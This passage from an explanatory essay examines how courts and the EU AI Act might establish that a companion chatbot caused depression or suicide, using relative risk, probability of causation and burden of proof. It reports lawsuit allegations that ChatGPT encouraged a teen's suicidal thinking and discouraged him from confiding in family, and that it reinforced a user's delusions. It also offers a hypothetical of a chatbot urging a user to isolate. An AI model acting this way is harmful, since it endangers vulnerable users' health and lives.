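The Act also doesn't explain how to combine probability with severity. Multiplying them can make an extreme but improbable harm look minor. Gil Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor considers how bad the harm would be before asking how likely it is. This would keep a small risk of suicide from being overlooked in an average. But if an assessor classed loneliness as too mild to investigate, nobody would estimate its probability, even if the chatbot made millions of people lonelier.

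### The doubling rule

After an injury, the relevant probability is the probability of causation, which is the chance that a person who used the chatbot and was injured would have escaped the injury without it. In an American civil case, the injured person usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers often translate as a probability above 50%.

Courts sometimes estimate this probability from the relative risk, which is the rate of injury among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users. If p₁ is the rate among users and p₀ the rate among non-users, then

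excess fraction = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − 1/(relative risk).

When the risk exactly doubles, the excess fraction is one half, because half of the users' injuries are beyond the number expected without the chatbot. In 1995 a US federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about birth defects and the anti-nausea drug Bendectin. Because the families relied on statistical evidence, the court required them to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. It added that a smaller increase could be enough alongside other evidence about a particular plaintiff.

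Suppose 2% of the chatbot's users become depressed within a year, compared with 1.5% of comparable non-users. The relative risk is 1.33 and the excess fraction is 25%, so a court that applied the doubling rule would reject a claim based on these rates alone. But the same rates are consistent with all three rows of this table.

| Per 100,000 users | Depressed either way | Depressed only with the chatbot | Depressed only without it | Probability of causation |
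|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot protects nobody | 1,500 | 500 | 0 | 25% |
| Chatbot protects 600 | 900 | 1,100 | 600 | 55% |
| Chatbot protects 1,500 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

The probability of causation could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 100%, which are the limits on the fraction harmed divided by the 2% of users who became depressed. It is exactly 25% only if the chatbot protects nobody from depression. Kawakami and Tian note that researchers often make this assumption when they study probabilities of causation. The assumption is doubtful for a companion chatbot, which could easily comfort some users and isolate others.

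The doubling rule can show that the chatbot probably caused a user's injury, but it can't show that it probably didn't. If the chatbot more than doubles the risk in a group, it caused more than half of the injuries among the group's users. If it raises the risk by less, it may still have caused most of them. Both conclusions require comparable non-users. A randomised trial could provide them, but it would need about 22,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% risk and a 1.5% risk. The probability that the chatbot caused a user's injury is also an average over a group, so it could change if the court considered only users who live alone.

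The rates don't show whether the chatbot probably caused Dana's depression, but a court can still decide her case based on who has the burden of proof. Normally Dana does, so she loses if she has no other evidence. If the maker instead had to prove that its chatbot probably *didn't* cause her depression, the maker would lose on the same figures.

Lawmakers can shift the burden of proving causation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made causation easier to prove in some cases, but withdrew it in February 2025, according to Paul Hastings' *European Commission and AI guidelines on prohibited practices*. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software. It requires courts to presume a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the link is likely. The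 company can then try to rebut the presumption.

### Greenland and Robins's objection

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object to treating the excess fraction as the probability of causation. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), they distinguish cases that wouldn't have happened without an exposure from cases that the exposure helped to cause. An exposure can contribute to an illness that the person would have developed later anyway, and the excess fraction can leave out that contribution even if the exposure protects nobody.

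Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 users become depressed, all by the end of March. Among 100,000 comparable non-users, 300 become depressed by the end of March and 1,500 by the end of December. The excess fraction is 85% if the court compares the groups at the end of March, but 25% if it compares them at the end of December. Someone whose depression started in March instead of October has lost seven months of good health, but a court using the December comparison would count her as unaffected.

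A study that recorded when people became depressed would reveal this shift, but it still might not determine how many cases the chatbot contributed to. The chatbot could have brought a few people's depression forward by a long time or many people's by a little. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how the chatbot causes depression. Greenland and Robins therefore argue that courts that require a doubled risk can wrongly deny compensation. They suggest basing compensation on expected years of life lost instead. For people with a given exposure, researchers can estimate the average loss by comparing average survival with and without the exposure, so they don't have to decide which deaths the exposure caused.

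### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known suits over chatbot injuries concern suicides, and they rely more on the content of conversations than on rates of harm. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did.

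In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he got around its safeguards. Like the parents' account, these are one side's claims and not a court's findings.

A history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that a person would have come to harm anyway, but it doesn't settle how likely the chatbot is to have made the difference. In the earlier example, the depression rate was 1.5% without the chatbot and 2% with it. A more vulnerable group might have a rate of 10% without it. If the chatbot adds half a percentage point to everyone's risk, the excess fraction in that group is about 5%. If it multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, the excess fraction is still 25%. If it mainly affects vulnerable people, the excess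 fraction is higher for them than for other users.

Megan Garcia sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI in a federal court in Florida in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleges that he had become dependent on one of its characters. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlement doesn't establish causation either, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

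In some cases the injured person never used the chatbot. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. A rate of harm among users would not count her death, but Article 5 of the AI Act also covers harm to "another person".

### Evidence about one person

Many courts refuse to decide a case on group rates alone. *The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou, 2022) describes rulings against "naked" statistical evidence in several countries. In the case of the heroin smuggler Charles Shonubi, an appeals court demanded specific evidence of how much he carried on his earlier trips. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, complied but protested that the rule had no legal basis and that judges should be free to weigh statistics like any other evidence.

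A rule based only on rates treats everyone in a group alike. Suppose 2,000 users become depressed and the chatbot caused 50.1% of the cases. If courts had no other evidence, all 2,000 users could win, including 998 whom the chatbot didn't injure. If it had caused 49.9%, all would lose, including the 998 it injured. Kotsoglou makes a similar point about a company that discriminates against 96% of its female employees. If the standard of proof is 95%, all the women win, and if the company discriminates against 94% instead, none of them do, even though no court has examined what happened to any of them.

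Kotsoglou sees the demand for specific evidence as a political choice to respect personal autonomy, not a scientific finding about which evidence is most reliable. Respect for autonomy is a reason to examine Dana's own history before deciding her case, even if doing so doesn't make verdicts more accurate on average. It is a weaker reason to reject her claim when rates are the only evidence anyone could have, because rejecting it also treats every injured user alike.

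The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that specific evidence is causally connected to the fact in dispute. A chat log is specific evidence of what the chatbot wrote to Dana, because the conversation produced the log. But it is less direct evidence that those words caused her depression, because a jury would have to rely on how people generally respond to such words.

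The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence depends on generalisations like this. We trust an eyewitness partly because people with a clear view are usually right about what they saw. DNA evidence depends explicitly on frequencies, since a match means little unless the profile is rare. Yet Kotsoglou notes that the Court of Appeal in England has let a jury consider a case based solely on the defendant's DNA being found on an object left at the crime scene.

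Chat logs could change the result in a case like Dana's. Suppose the probability of causation is 25% before anyone reads them, which makes the odds 1 to 3. Suppose also that in the logs, the chatbot urges her to stop seeing her friends. If such messages are six times as common among users whose depression the chatbot caused as among other depressed users, the odds become 6 to 3 and the probability rises to 67%, which is enough to show that causation is more likely than not.

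But nobody can get the figure of six by counting, because nobody can tell which of the depressed users would have stayed well without the chatbot. An expert witness would have to estimate it from knowledge of how isolation affects people, and the maker's expert could give a different estimate.
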